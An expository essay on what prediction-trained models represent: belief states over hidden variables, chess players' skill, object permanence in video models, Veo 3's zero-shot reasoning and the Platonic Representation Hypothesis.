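Anyone who knows the rules of Othello and the moves so far can work out the whole position, but in card games some cards are hidden. Suppose a dealer shuffles an ace and a king and gives a player one of them face down. The player then bets or passes in several rounds, and the record shows only these actions. The player bets 80% of the time with the ace and 20% of the time with the king.

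Before the first round, each card has a probability of 0.5. If the player bets, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each card by the probability of a bet with that card, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(ace | bet) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The probability of a bet in the next round is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5. After a second bet, the probability of an ace rises to about 0.94, and the probability of a third bet rises to about 0.76. A model that predicts these records well must do this calculation or something equivalent.

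The card stays the same throughout, but in other processes the hidden state changes as tokens appear. If b(*i*) is the probability of hidden state *i*, the new probability of state *j* after token *x* is

b′(*j*) = Σᵢ b(*i*) P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*),

where P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that the process produces *x* and moves from *i* to *j*, and P(*x*) is the overall probability of *x* given b. Researchers call b a belief state, although the term doesn't imply that a network believes anything.

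Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside small transformers. One of their processes has three hidden states and produces the tokens A, B and C. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Updating the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each token produces a fractal pattern of points. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

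The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the map was fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made all the points collapse to the centre of the triangle.

A second process shows that such a network can keep information it doesn't need yet. The process produces two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states well (R² of 0.95) but distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, which was spread over several layers.

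In Othello, the belief state puts all its probability on one board. Shai and colleagues suggest that this explains why networks trained on such games represent the board. Their own experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states, and they didn't edit the networks' activations.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied a transformer trained on the output of two simple automata that respond to each other. They replaced the network's belief state for one automaton with the one from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way from the original ones to those that Bayes' rule gives for the inserted belief. The edit didn't work for every process they tried.

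Models that learned from language can also do this with unfamiliar data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states, and the best R² for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting an unrelated belief state made the models' predictions much worse, while inserting the correct one left them about as good as before.

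The results are weaker in ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. A probe identified the variable's current value correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text was generated.

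### Poker

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a model based on GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em, a card game in which each player combines two private cards with shared cards on the table. A non-linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. But the rank follows from cards listed in the game record, so this result doesn't concern hidden cards.

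A more relevant probe estimated equity, a player's chance of winning, after the researchers had masked everyone else's private cards. Its estimates correlated at 0.59 with those from simulated games. Equity depends partly on the hidden cards, but a pair of aces is strong against almost any hand, so the probe may have relied mainly on the visible cards.

The researchers' own theory suggests a stricter test, using a linear probe. Equity, the chance of winning, is an average over the possible hidden cards, weighted by their probabilities. If the network stored those probabilities linearly, a linear probe should be able to read equity. However, Kamel and colleagues report only a non-linear probe. They also propose editing the activations to see whether the predicted actions change, but report no such edits. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps probabilities for the opponents'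 cards. Reading those probabilities directly, as Shai and colleagues did for their processes, would give stronger evidence.

### Objects outside the frame

Video models have a similar task when something leaves the picture. According to heise online's news report *Genie 3*, the DOOM model built by Valevski and colleagues can keep track of the positions of unseen enemies and the remaining ammunition for only a few seconds.

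Later models retain more. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 could remember parts of a generated world that were out of view and draw them accurately when they returned. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) introduced its successor, Genie 3, which generates a world from a written prompt at 24 frames per second as the user moves through it. They report that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. In one of their examples, the trees beside a building look the same each time they reappear. The model generates each frame from the prompt, the user's actions and what it has already generated, without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene.

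These are the developers' own demonstrations. Current systems look less capable on benchmarks from 2026. *MemoBench* (2026) uses 360 clips in which objects disappear and reappear, and no model scored above 0.6 for bringing objects back. Some models seemed more consistent than they were because they generated almost static video in which nothing left the frame.

When something reappears correctly in a generated video, the model may only have copied it. Video models usually have access to some of their earlier frames, so when the camera returns to an earlier position, they can reuse an old picture without representing where anything is. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two kinds of return. In one, the camera turns away and comes back to an earlier view. In the other, it moves to a new position and looks back at the same scene, so the objects should have different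 sizes and overlap differently.

In tests of eight models, including Genie 3, new views were generally harder than old ones. We would expect this if the models rely partly on stored pictures. But a new view can also reveal surfaces that the camera has never shown, which makes it harder even for a model with a perfect memory of the scene.

The researchers ran the test in two ways. Six of the models continued from the same recorded video, and all eight generated a complete journey of their own. A model's strengths and weaknesses could differ markedly between the two, because errors earlier in a self-generated journey also affect what the model draws at the end. The researchers tested Genie 3 only in the second way, so its results don't measure memory alone.

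Unseen things can also change. If the camera turns away from a filling bath, the water should be higher when it turns back. In *WorldMemBench* (2026), 60 of the 260 cases involve such off-screen changes. HY-WorldPlay was the best of nine models on all seven measures of how well static things persist, yet it started only 31.7% of the events the test prescribed. An event that never starts can't continue off screen, so the low figure may reflect a failure to follow instructions as much as a failure of memory. Still, keeping an old picture is not enough for this task, because the correct picture is new to the model.

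Training on suitable examples may help. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 1.5 million computer-generated examples about object permanence and solidity, and a 300-question exam. A model they trained further on these examples did best in its category. They designed the examples and the exam together, so it is less clear how much the improvement would carry over to ordinary video.

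### What a single picture cannot express

A model can track a card or a chair without representing anything outside the present situation. Language constantly represents such things, and pictures lack some of the means to do so. Words need not resemble what they stand for, and Hockett thought the great advantage of this was that it put no limit on what people can communicate about.

A speaker who says "She did not wear the blue dress yesterday" denies something, places it on the previous day, and refers to one particular woman. A single picture can't do any of this by likeness alone, and the projection account of pictures helps to explain why.

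**Negation.** On that account, a picture's content lies within the set of scenes and viewpoints that would produce it, and all the scenes look the same from those viewpoints. The sentence "She didn't wear the blue dress" is true of scenes that look nothing alike, such as those where she wore a red dress, stayed in her pyjamas or left the blue dress in the shop. A full-length photograph of her in red rules out the blue dress at that moment, but only by showing what she wore instead. It also shows her shoes and hair, which the sentence leaves open. A red line through a drawing of a blue dress can mean "not this dress", but it does so by convention, so the line is a symbol in Peirce's sense rather than an icon.

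**Tense.** The set contains scenes and viewpoints, but nothing that relates a scene to the day someone looks at the picture. A photograph of her at breakfast looks the same the next morning and ten years later, whereas the day that "yesterday" refers to depends on when someone says it.

**Names.** A picture that resembles the woman also resembles her identical twin, so it needs a causal connection or a caption to be about one of them. A name doesn't depend on likeness, so people can use one for a person whose appearance nobody remembers.

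A sequence of images can express more than a single image. If one frame shows a woman in blue and the next a woman in red, continuity between the frames can show that she is the same woman, and their order shows that she changed from blue to red. Order can show that one event came before another, but not that it happened yesterday. Picture stories can also show things that are unreal within the story. Abusch and Rooth study sequences in which one panel shows a character looking and the next shows what the character sees, which may be a hallucination. The second panel may look like any other, so the reader has to infer from its place in the story that it shows something unreal.

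Another partial exception is a picture within a picture. A portrait on the wall of a photographed room shows someone who need not be in the room, and may be long dead. A video model might learn to treat the person in the portrait differently from a person in the room. When the camera moves sideways, the person in the room should shift relative to the wallpaper, while the person in the portrait should not. However, getting this right would show only that the model treats the portrait as flat, as it would treat a painted pattern, and that doesn't require representing an absent person.

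A photograph of a handwritten note can express everything in the sentence about the dress, but only because the note contains that sentence. A model trained on many such photographs is also trained on language. Some models also have difficulty drawing words correctly. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 often generates legible text only when the user has included that text in the prompt.

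### Things that never happened

An image generator can produce a convincing portrait of somebody who never existed. The portrait has spatial content, since it shows a face of a certain shape in a certain light. But it isn't false by itself, because the generator doesn't supply a particular scene for it to misrepresent. It becomes part of a false claim if someone publishes it as a photograph of a witness to a crime, or part of a fiction if a novelist uses it to illustrate a character. Until then, it shows a kind of face without being about anyone. This is true even if a real woman happens to look exactly like it, because resemblance alone doesn't make a picture about someone, just as it doesn't make the ant's line in the sand about Churchill.

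A new Harry Potter story written by a language model is about J. K. Rowling's character because the name has a history of use that goes back to her novels. The story can therefore get Harry wrong, for example by giving him the wrong parents, but nobody would call it false just because no such boy exists. The model can also write "Harry Potter is not a real person", which a picture can't express without writing or some other convention.

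A legal Othello game that nobody has played has the same list of moves it would have if two people had played it. The notation can't mark a game as imaginary, and nothing in such lists would teach a model to distinguish played games from unplayed ones. If someone presents a generated game as a record of a real match, the error is in that claim, as it is with the portrait.

Programs come closer to language because they express possibilities in a way that moves and pixels do not. The four-line program would print 3 if someone ran it, and its code determines this even if nobody ever does. A program can also contain a condition that is never met, such as `if x > 100`, and the instructions that follow still determine what would happen if it were. A model that predicts what an unused branch would do is predicting something merely possible. Yet code on its own doesn't place anything in the past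 or mark it as fiction.

| Data | Negation | Time | Particular individuals | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "not" | tense and words such as "yesterday" | names | "if" and "would" |
| Programs | `not`, `!=` | order of steps | names for stored values | conditions and unused branches |
| Lists of moves | none | order of moves | squares, but not particular discs | none in a plain list |
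| Single picture | only by convention | none | only through a cause or a label | only by convention |
| Image sequence | can show that something is gone | order of frames | continuity between frames | only by convention |

Simulators can generate alternatives from any of these data. Google DeepMind started Genie 2 several times from the same frame with different actions, and described the resulting videos as a way to simulate counterfactual experiences. But a video of what would have happened if the player had turned left looks just like a video of a player who did turn left. People who compare the videos know they are alternatives, but nothing in either video marks it as one. A simulator can also produce different outcomes on different runs without representing them as possible, just as a die can land on any of its six faces without representing any of those outcomes.

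### Is prediction over hidden states already displacement?

The case for counting it begins with the face-down card, which appears nowhere in the record. A good predictor still keeps a probability for each card it might be. If the card is the ace, the probability of the king concerns a situation that doesn't exist. Ehrlich and colleagues' edits show that a network can use such probabilities, and the process with three digits shows that a network can keep information it has no immediate use for.

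Hockett's standard for displacement is also low, since he counted the bee's dance even though it has no negation, tense or names. It seems arbitrary to accept that the speed of a dance can be about distant nectar but deny that a model's activation can be about a hidden card.

One reply is that Hockett was describing communication, and he distinguished signals from side effects. A dog's panting may inform other dogs that it is hot, but panting is part of being hot, not a signal that means it. A network's activations only feed its own later layers, so they aren't messages either. Hockett's term therefore doesn't apply to them, but they could still represent something absent, just as a person can think about yesterday without telling anyone.

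The card example also gives the sceptic a better argument. Each bet multiplies the odds of an ace by four and each pass divides them by four, so the odds are 4 to the power of bets minus passes. A network that kept only a count of bets minus passes would have all the information in the belief state. As with Othello, the records could not be used to tell whether a network tracks what is hidden or summarises the visible past.

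This argument does not show that the network represents nothing hidden. A poker player who judges an opponent's cards entirely from the betting also relies on a summary of the past, and we still say that the player has a view about the cards. But a player who is almost sure that a card is the ace can also suppose that it is the king, work out what would follow, and then return to the original opinion. Giving the king a probability of 0.06 is different, because that probability goes directly into the forecast of the next bet. People can also talk about yesterday's game when it has no bearing on today's, whereas training does not reward a predictor for keeping information that never helps it predict.

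The experiments therefore provide evidence that models can represent hidden parts of a situation that is still producing data, which is roughly the kind of displacement found in bee communication. The evidence is strongest for small artificial processes and weaker for poker and video. It doesn't show that a model trained only on moves or pictures represents anything as past or as merely possible.

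Researchers could use chess records to test the last of these. Annotators often add moves that nobody played, as in "3.Bb5 (3.Bc4 Bc5) 3...a6". Here White moved the bishop to b5, and the brackets show an alternative in which it went to c4. To predict such records, a model has to follow the unplayed moves inside the brackets and return to the real position when they close. Researchers could generate the records from random legal moves to exclude language and human strategy. They could then probe the model's activations inside the brackets to see whether it represents the bishop on c4 while retaining the information that it is really on b5.

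## Inferring the author, player or agent behind the data

The face-down card stayed the same from one bet to the next, so each bet was evidence about it. The writer of a text usually stays the same too, so each word is evidence about the writer. Suppose half the writers in a collection are careless and write "it's" instead of "its" 40% of the time, while the other half do so 2% of the time. The chance that the first "its" in a text is wrong is 21%. After one mistake, there is a 95% chance that the writer is one of the careless ones, and the chance that the next "its" is wrong rises to 38%.

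A writer's profession, mood and opinions also affect which words come next, so prediction rewards a model for inferring them even if the text never mentions them. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a related, informal argument that a document's beginning and continuation share their author's wording and style, so a model that learns to predict one from the other should use part of its internal representation for these.

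### How much of a mind the data record

A record of a human chess game consists almost entirely of choices. The rules usually leave a player many legal moves, and the player picks one for reasons that aren't in the record. The two players take turns, so estimating the strength and habits of both can improve a model's predictions.

In a randomly generated Othello game, a program gives every legal move the same probability, so once a model has recovered the board, no further fact about the "player" can improve its predictions.

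A photographer chooses where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the button. These few choices affect the whole picture, but after that, light determines the pixels. A model can predict better by learning that photographers tend to hold the camera level and place faces near the middle, but it rarely needs to know much about the individual photographer.

Nobody chooses the individual frames of surveillance footage, although someone chose the camera's position when installing it. A model could still predict the next frames better by inferring the goals of the people filmed. For example, someone who walks towards a parked car with keys in hand will probably open the door. That person is part of the scene, whereas the author of a text produces the tokens. A novel involves both kinds of mind, such as a character who tells a lie and the novelist who decided that she would.

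### Reading a chess player's strength

A chess model that makes weak moves may only be imitating weak players. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tests whether such a model estimates the players' skill.

Karvonen trained two small GPT-style networks, starting from random weights, on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and received neither the rules nor the players' ratings. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. When Karvonen erased a piece from this network's internal representation of the board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The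 network tracked the board, as Othello-GPT does, although it had learned from human games.

Karvonen then looked for the players' strength, as measured by their Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. A probe that estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 was wrong by 150 points on average. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong by only 215, because most games in the collection had ratings between 1550 and 1900. To make the test clearer, Karvonen kept only players rated below 1550 or above 2050 and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

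The skill probe worked best on the last layer, while the board probes worked best on the twelfth. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates the player's skill in parallel with computing the board and a range of possible moves, then uses the estimate to choose a move.

To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players. The difference between the two averages is a "skill vector". The networks then played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo, with the vector added, subtracted or left out. Some of the games started from a position produced by 20 random moves.

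| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The figures are win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win. The gain from adding the vector is more informative than the drop from subtracting it, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse but hardly any would make it play better. Karvonen checked that over 98% of the network's moves stayed legal after the subtraction, but damage could still explain the drop. In games with a random start, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate to 2.6 times its original value, so the unchanged network must have been capable of better moves than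 it was making.

Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classed 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill, which supports this explanation. But the probe had only two classes, neither of which meant that nobody had chosen the moves, and the network had been trained only on games between people. A network trained on both human and random games would predict better if it distinguished them, and a probe with a third class for randomly generated moves could test whether it does.

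The improvement from a normal start was much smaller. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the training games was 1,690, above the network's level, so the network may already have been playing about as well as it could.

The skill vector might also contain more than skill. Strong and weak players reach different positions by turn 25, so part of the vector may represent how orderly the game is rather than the player's skill. An estimate of strength is also much less than a model of a person, because a cautious player and a reckless one may have the same rating but choose quite different moves.

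### Playing better than everyone in the data

A model trained to predict the moves of weak players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three 50-million-parameter chess models on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The 1000 and 1300 models could reach a rating of about 1500.

This depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how closely the moves drawn follow the models' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each move with the probability the model gives it, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable move.

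Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A perfect predictor of their moves gives the best move a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it plays that move 40% of the time, as the players do. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move almost every time, because no single mistake is as common. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

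They also prove that a low temperature is necessary, under some simplifying assumptions. If *k* players are equally likely to have made the move in any position *x*, a perfect predictor learns the average of their probabilities for each move *y*:

f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ fᵢ(*y* | *x*).

The model's expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues note that this might change if some players were more likely than others to face a given position. A model could then give more weight to some players, which would require it to infer something about who is playing.

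A majority vote removes only mistakes that players don't share. If most players fall into the same trap, the losing move is the most probable one, and at a low temperature the model will play it every time. So the data must also be diverse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity is why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. They found less variety in the moves played in common positions when the training games included stronger players. They could not check this for most of the middle of the game, because most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data.

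The network's size may be another reason. The larger of Karvonen's networks had the same number of parameters and also played below the average level of its training games.

Lowering the temperature made a large difference in a few positions rather than a small one in all of them. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions, as we would expect if the model mainly avoided occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues claim only that errors cancel out, and say they have no evidence that the models find solutions a human expert could not devise.

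Sampling at a low temperature removes many of the errors that made the original players weak, so a player in a game generated this way doesn't correspond to anybody in the training data. Karvonen's skill vector instead made a network continue a game as if stronger people were playing it.

Other work controls more directly whose play a model learns. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their ratings with Maia, a set of networks from 2020 that each learned to imitate people in a narrow range of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200. A Maia network doesn't have to infer the general strength of its players, because its developers have already sorted them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces human players with simulated experts who each know different facts. It distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the sources of its data: skill denoising, skill selection and skill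 generalization. Denoising is the cancelling of errors described above. Selection, roughly, means relying on different experts for different questions, so a model benefits from learning which sources are good at what.

### Levine's explanation for the lead of language models

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, thinks language models developed general abilities before video models did because text comes from minds. Both kinds of model learn by prediction, and video contains a great deal of information about the physical world. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Position* that much of this information is hard to put into words. They also observed that video generation was still used mostly for entertainment, while language models had had a much wider effect.

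*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) argues that people learned about the world from experience and that their writing contains the results. A language model can copy some of these results without learning the way people did, which Levine compares to a very indirect way of scanning human brains. A video model, by contrast, must work out for itself what people already know. If Levine is right, the success of language models is weak evidence that they learn about the world as people do.

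Levine gave an example in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could use all its capacity to predict how ice particles move in the clouds and learn nothing about the people. Language models face less of this problem because writers have already selected what matters to people. Levine thinks robots might avoid it because their tasks would help them focus on the relevant parts of a scene.

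Others have used Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall, to make the opposite point. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University describe text as a lossy compression of reality, and language models as describing shadows without ever seeing the objects that cast them. The two views are compatible. A written account of a chess game leaves out the players' faces and the grain of the board, which helps someone who wants to learn chess, even though it is a loss for anyone interested in faces or wood.

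In Manyika and LeCun (2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun says that self-supervised learning has proved much harder with video than with text. Another possible explanation is the format of the data, which has nothing to do with minds. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.

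Random Othello games partly separate the two explanations, because they are as easy to tokenize as text but record no thought. Othello-GPT learned the rules very well from these games, but they contained no strategy to learn. So a convenient format isn't enough to give a model abilities that depend on human thought. A more direct test would train one model on the written moves of human chess games and another on films of the same games. Both datasets would record the same choices, so a large difference in how quickly the models learned to play would be evidence that the format matters.

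### What Veo 3 can do

Levine's argument implies that video models should have trouble with tasks other than making videos. A few months later, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested Google's video model Veo 3 on such tasks in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and treated the eight-second video it generated as its answer. To test whether it could solve a maze, for example, they asked for a video in which a red circle moves along the white path to a green circle.

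The researchers analysed 18,384 videos. For each of 62 tasks, they generated 12 videos and judged the results themselves. The tasks included removing blur, showing which objects float, removing objects from a pile in a physically plausible order, and using a tool. The researchers took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a generous standard because one success in twelve can be luck on an easy task.

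They measured seven further tasks more systematically. The table gives results for four of them, with the best of ten attempts counted each time.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Separating the objects in a picture (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals | up to 93% | around chance for Veo 2 |
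| Solving 5-by-5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Counting the best of ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved them on only 14% of attempts would score 78% with ten tries. But Veo 2 also had ten attempts, so the improvement between the two models is real. Google announced them only about five months apart.

Veo 3 also did much better than Veo 2 at completing symmetrical patterns, although the wording of the instruction changed its single-attempt score by up to 64 percentage points. It could complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but it scored below the 33% expected from guessing when the object was reflected or rotated, so it seems to have been making the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

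A language model may have supplied some of the answers. Google's service uses one to rewrite instructions before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the Sudoku solutions probably came from this rewriter. They treated the rewriter and the video model as a single system. As a check, they gave the starting pictures to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own, and it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task. When they gave it the mazes as typed characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes and worse on 9-by-9 ones.

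This makes it unlikely that the rewriter solved the mazes alone, but the check covered only three tasks. A rewriter could also help without solving anything, by turning a vague instruction into a detailed description of the video. Even without a rewriter, Veo 3 can follow written instructions only because it has learned how language relates to video, so its abilities are not those of a language-free model.

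Later tests also favour video models more than we would expect from Levine's argument. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared a pretrained language model with a pretrained video model. They added small adapters to both and gave each the same tasks in its usual format. The tasks included route planning, visual games and ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The video model needed fewer examples to learn them. This is a fairer comparison than giving pictures to Gemini, but the tasks are all spatial, which suits a model trained on video. The comparison also measures how quickly the models learn, and the model that learns faster at first might not end with the higher score.

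*Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports that the leading video models perform strongly on the tasks in its title and on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning about abstract patterns. If such a model takes written instructions, the same doubt applies about how much language contributes to its results.

These results count against a strong version of Levine's claim, that video models would only ever produce more video. His explanation for why language models were first could still be right, because Veo 3 is well behind specialised models on several tasks and fails at others, such as planning how to get a sofa through a small door.

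But people film lessons, record their screens and edit their footage, so "video records only the world" is an exaggeration. Veo 3 separated objects better when the researchers asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 compared with 0.66), which they suggest is because film-makers often use green screens. If so, the model learned a human working practice from its videos. A better test of Levine's explanation would compare a model trained on videos like these with one trained only on footage from unattended cameras, without captions for either.

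### Simulators of data that nobody wrote

The distinction between simulator and simulacrum doesn't require an agent. A disc in a generated Othello game and a cloud in a generated video are both simulacra, distinct from the networks that generated them. However, janus used the distinction mainly to explain failures, comparing them to a student failing an exam, which nobody blames on the laws of physics. For that explanation to apply, the data must contain something that can do badly even when the model predicts well.

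When a model predicts the moves of a weak chess player, a blunder can be an excellent prediction. This affected Karvonen's tests with random starts, where the unchanged network's win rate greatly understated how well it could play. In randomly generated Othello games, the only possible mistake is an illegal move. No training game contained one, so when Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, the error can't be attributed to a player.

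Generated surveillance footage can contain both human mistakes and model errors. A pedestrian tripping over a kerb is a human mistake that the model may have predicted well, while a pedestrian walking through a lamp post is a model error. Generated photographs contain fewer human mistakes. A tilted horizon may be a good prediction of a careless photographer's work, but shadows that imply two suns are almost always a model error.

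A model's output is a better guide to its abilities when no agent produced the data. Othello-GPT's error rate on random games directly measures how well it predicts legal moves, while a chess model's win rate also depends on which player it is imitating.

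## Whether models of pictures and models of text form the same concepts

Researchers can check a chess model's activations against the actual board position. They have no such reference for a concept like "lemon", but they can compare two models with each other. If a model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text both represent lemons as similar to limes and very different from tennis balls, they may have formed similar concepts from very different data.

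To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take captioned photographs, give the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and measure the distances between items within each model. They then check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both. They compare distances because the two models' activations don't correspond number by number, since each network produces lists of its own length and arranges them in its own way.

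### An example with four items

A vision model might group captioned photographs of a lemon, a lime, a tennis ball and a tennis racket mainly by shape and colour, while a language model might group them by topic.

| Item | Nearest photograph | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball | lime | no |
| Lime | lemon | lemon | yes |
| Tennis ball | lemon | racket | no |
| Racket | tennis ball | tennis ball | yes |

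Two of the four items match, so the score is 0.5. For *n* items with *k* neighbours each, the score is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |Vₖ(*i*) ∩ Lₖ(*i*)| / *k*,

where Vₖ(*i*) is the set of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in the vision model, and Lₖ(*i*) is the same set for the language model. Random neighbours would give an average score of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is a third here, so 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds. With *k* = 3, any two models would score 1, because each item has only three others to choose from.

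The score also ignores distances. The racket counts as a match even if its photograph is only slightly closer to the ball's than to the lemon's, while its caption is very close to the ball's.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this measure to support the hypothesis that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

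Their theoretical argument starts from a simplified world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. They show that certain networks learn to make the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* match, up to a constant,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. If lemons and limes occur together three times as often as they would by chance, this value is log 3, or about 1.10. It is the same for pictures and descriptions, because each picture corresponds to one description and so has the same probability. Networks trained on either should therefore learn the same similarities.

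Colours are a real example. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs. They also estimated similarity from language models' activations for sentences about 20 colour words. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them.

For the main test, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and set *k* to 10. They compared every layer of each vision model with every layer of each language model and kept the highest score for each pair. The match was closer for language models that predicted text better and for better vision models. CLIP, which learned from captions, scored higher than vision models trained without them.

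The highest score was only 0.16. At that score, an item shared an average of 1.6 of its ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain. They also accepted that pictures and texts don't correspond one to one. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and captions leave out most of what a picture shows. More detailed captions raised the scores.

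### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger models might score higher on similarity even if they shared nothing. First, some similarity measures rise with the length of the activation lists, even for random data. Second, larger models tend to have more layers to compare, and the best score from many comparisons is likely to be high by chance. For example, a vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 give 288 pairs of layers.

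To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions among the pictures many times, finding the best score across all layers each time. They chose a threshold *t* that only about 5% of shuffled scores would exceed, and converted each real score *s* to (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or to zero if *s* was below *t*.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in a collection at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours didn't match across models, though. They concluded that models converge only on which items are close to which, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

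You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison mixes up two differences. CKA covers the whole collection rather than small neighbourhoods, but it also depends on the exact strength of similarities rather than just on which items are neighbours. To separate the two, they linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everything, and counted the links that the two models' trees shared. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also generally rose with model size.

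A further test reduced the credit for a shared neighbour when the two models disagreed on its distance. When a 10% difference reduced the credit by 9%, the score kept 85.6% of its original value. When the same difference reduced the credit by 61%, the score kept 39.2%. In a stricter version, where even a 1% difference reduced the credit by 63%, it kept 5.8%. Few networks trained on different data could be expected to pass this strictest version. The rise in the score with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative than the low score itself.

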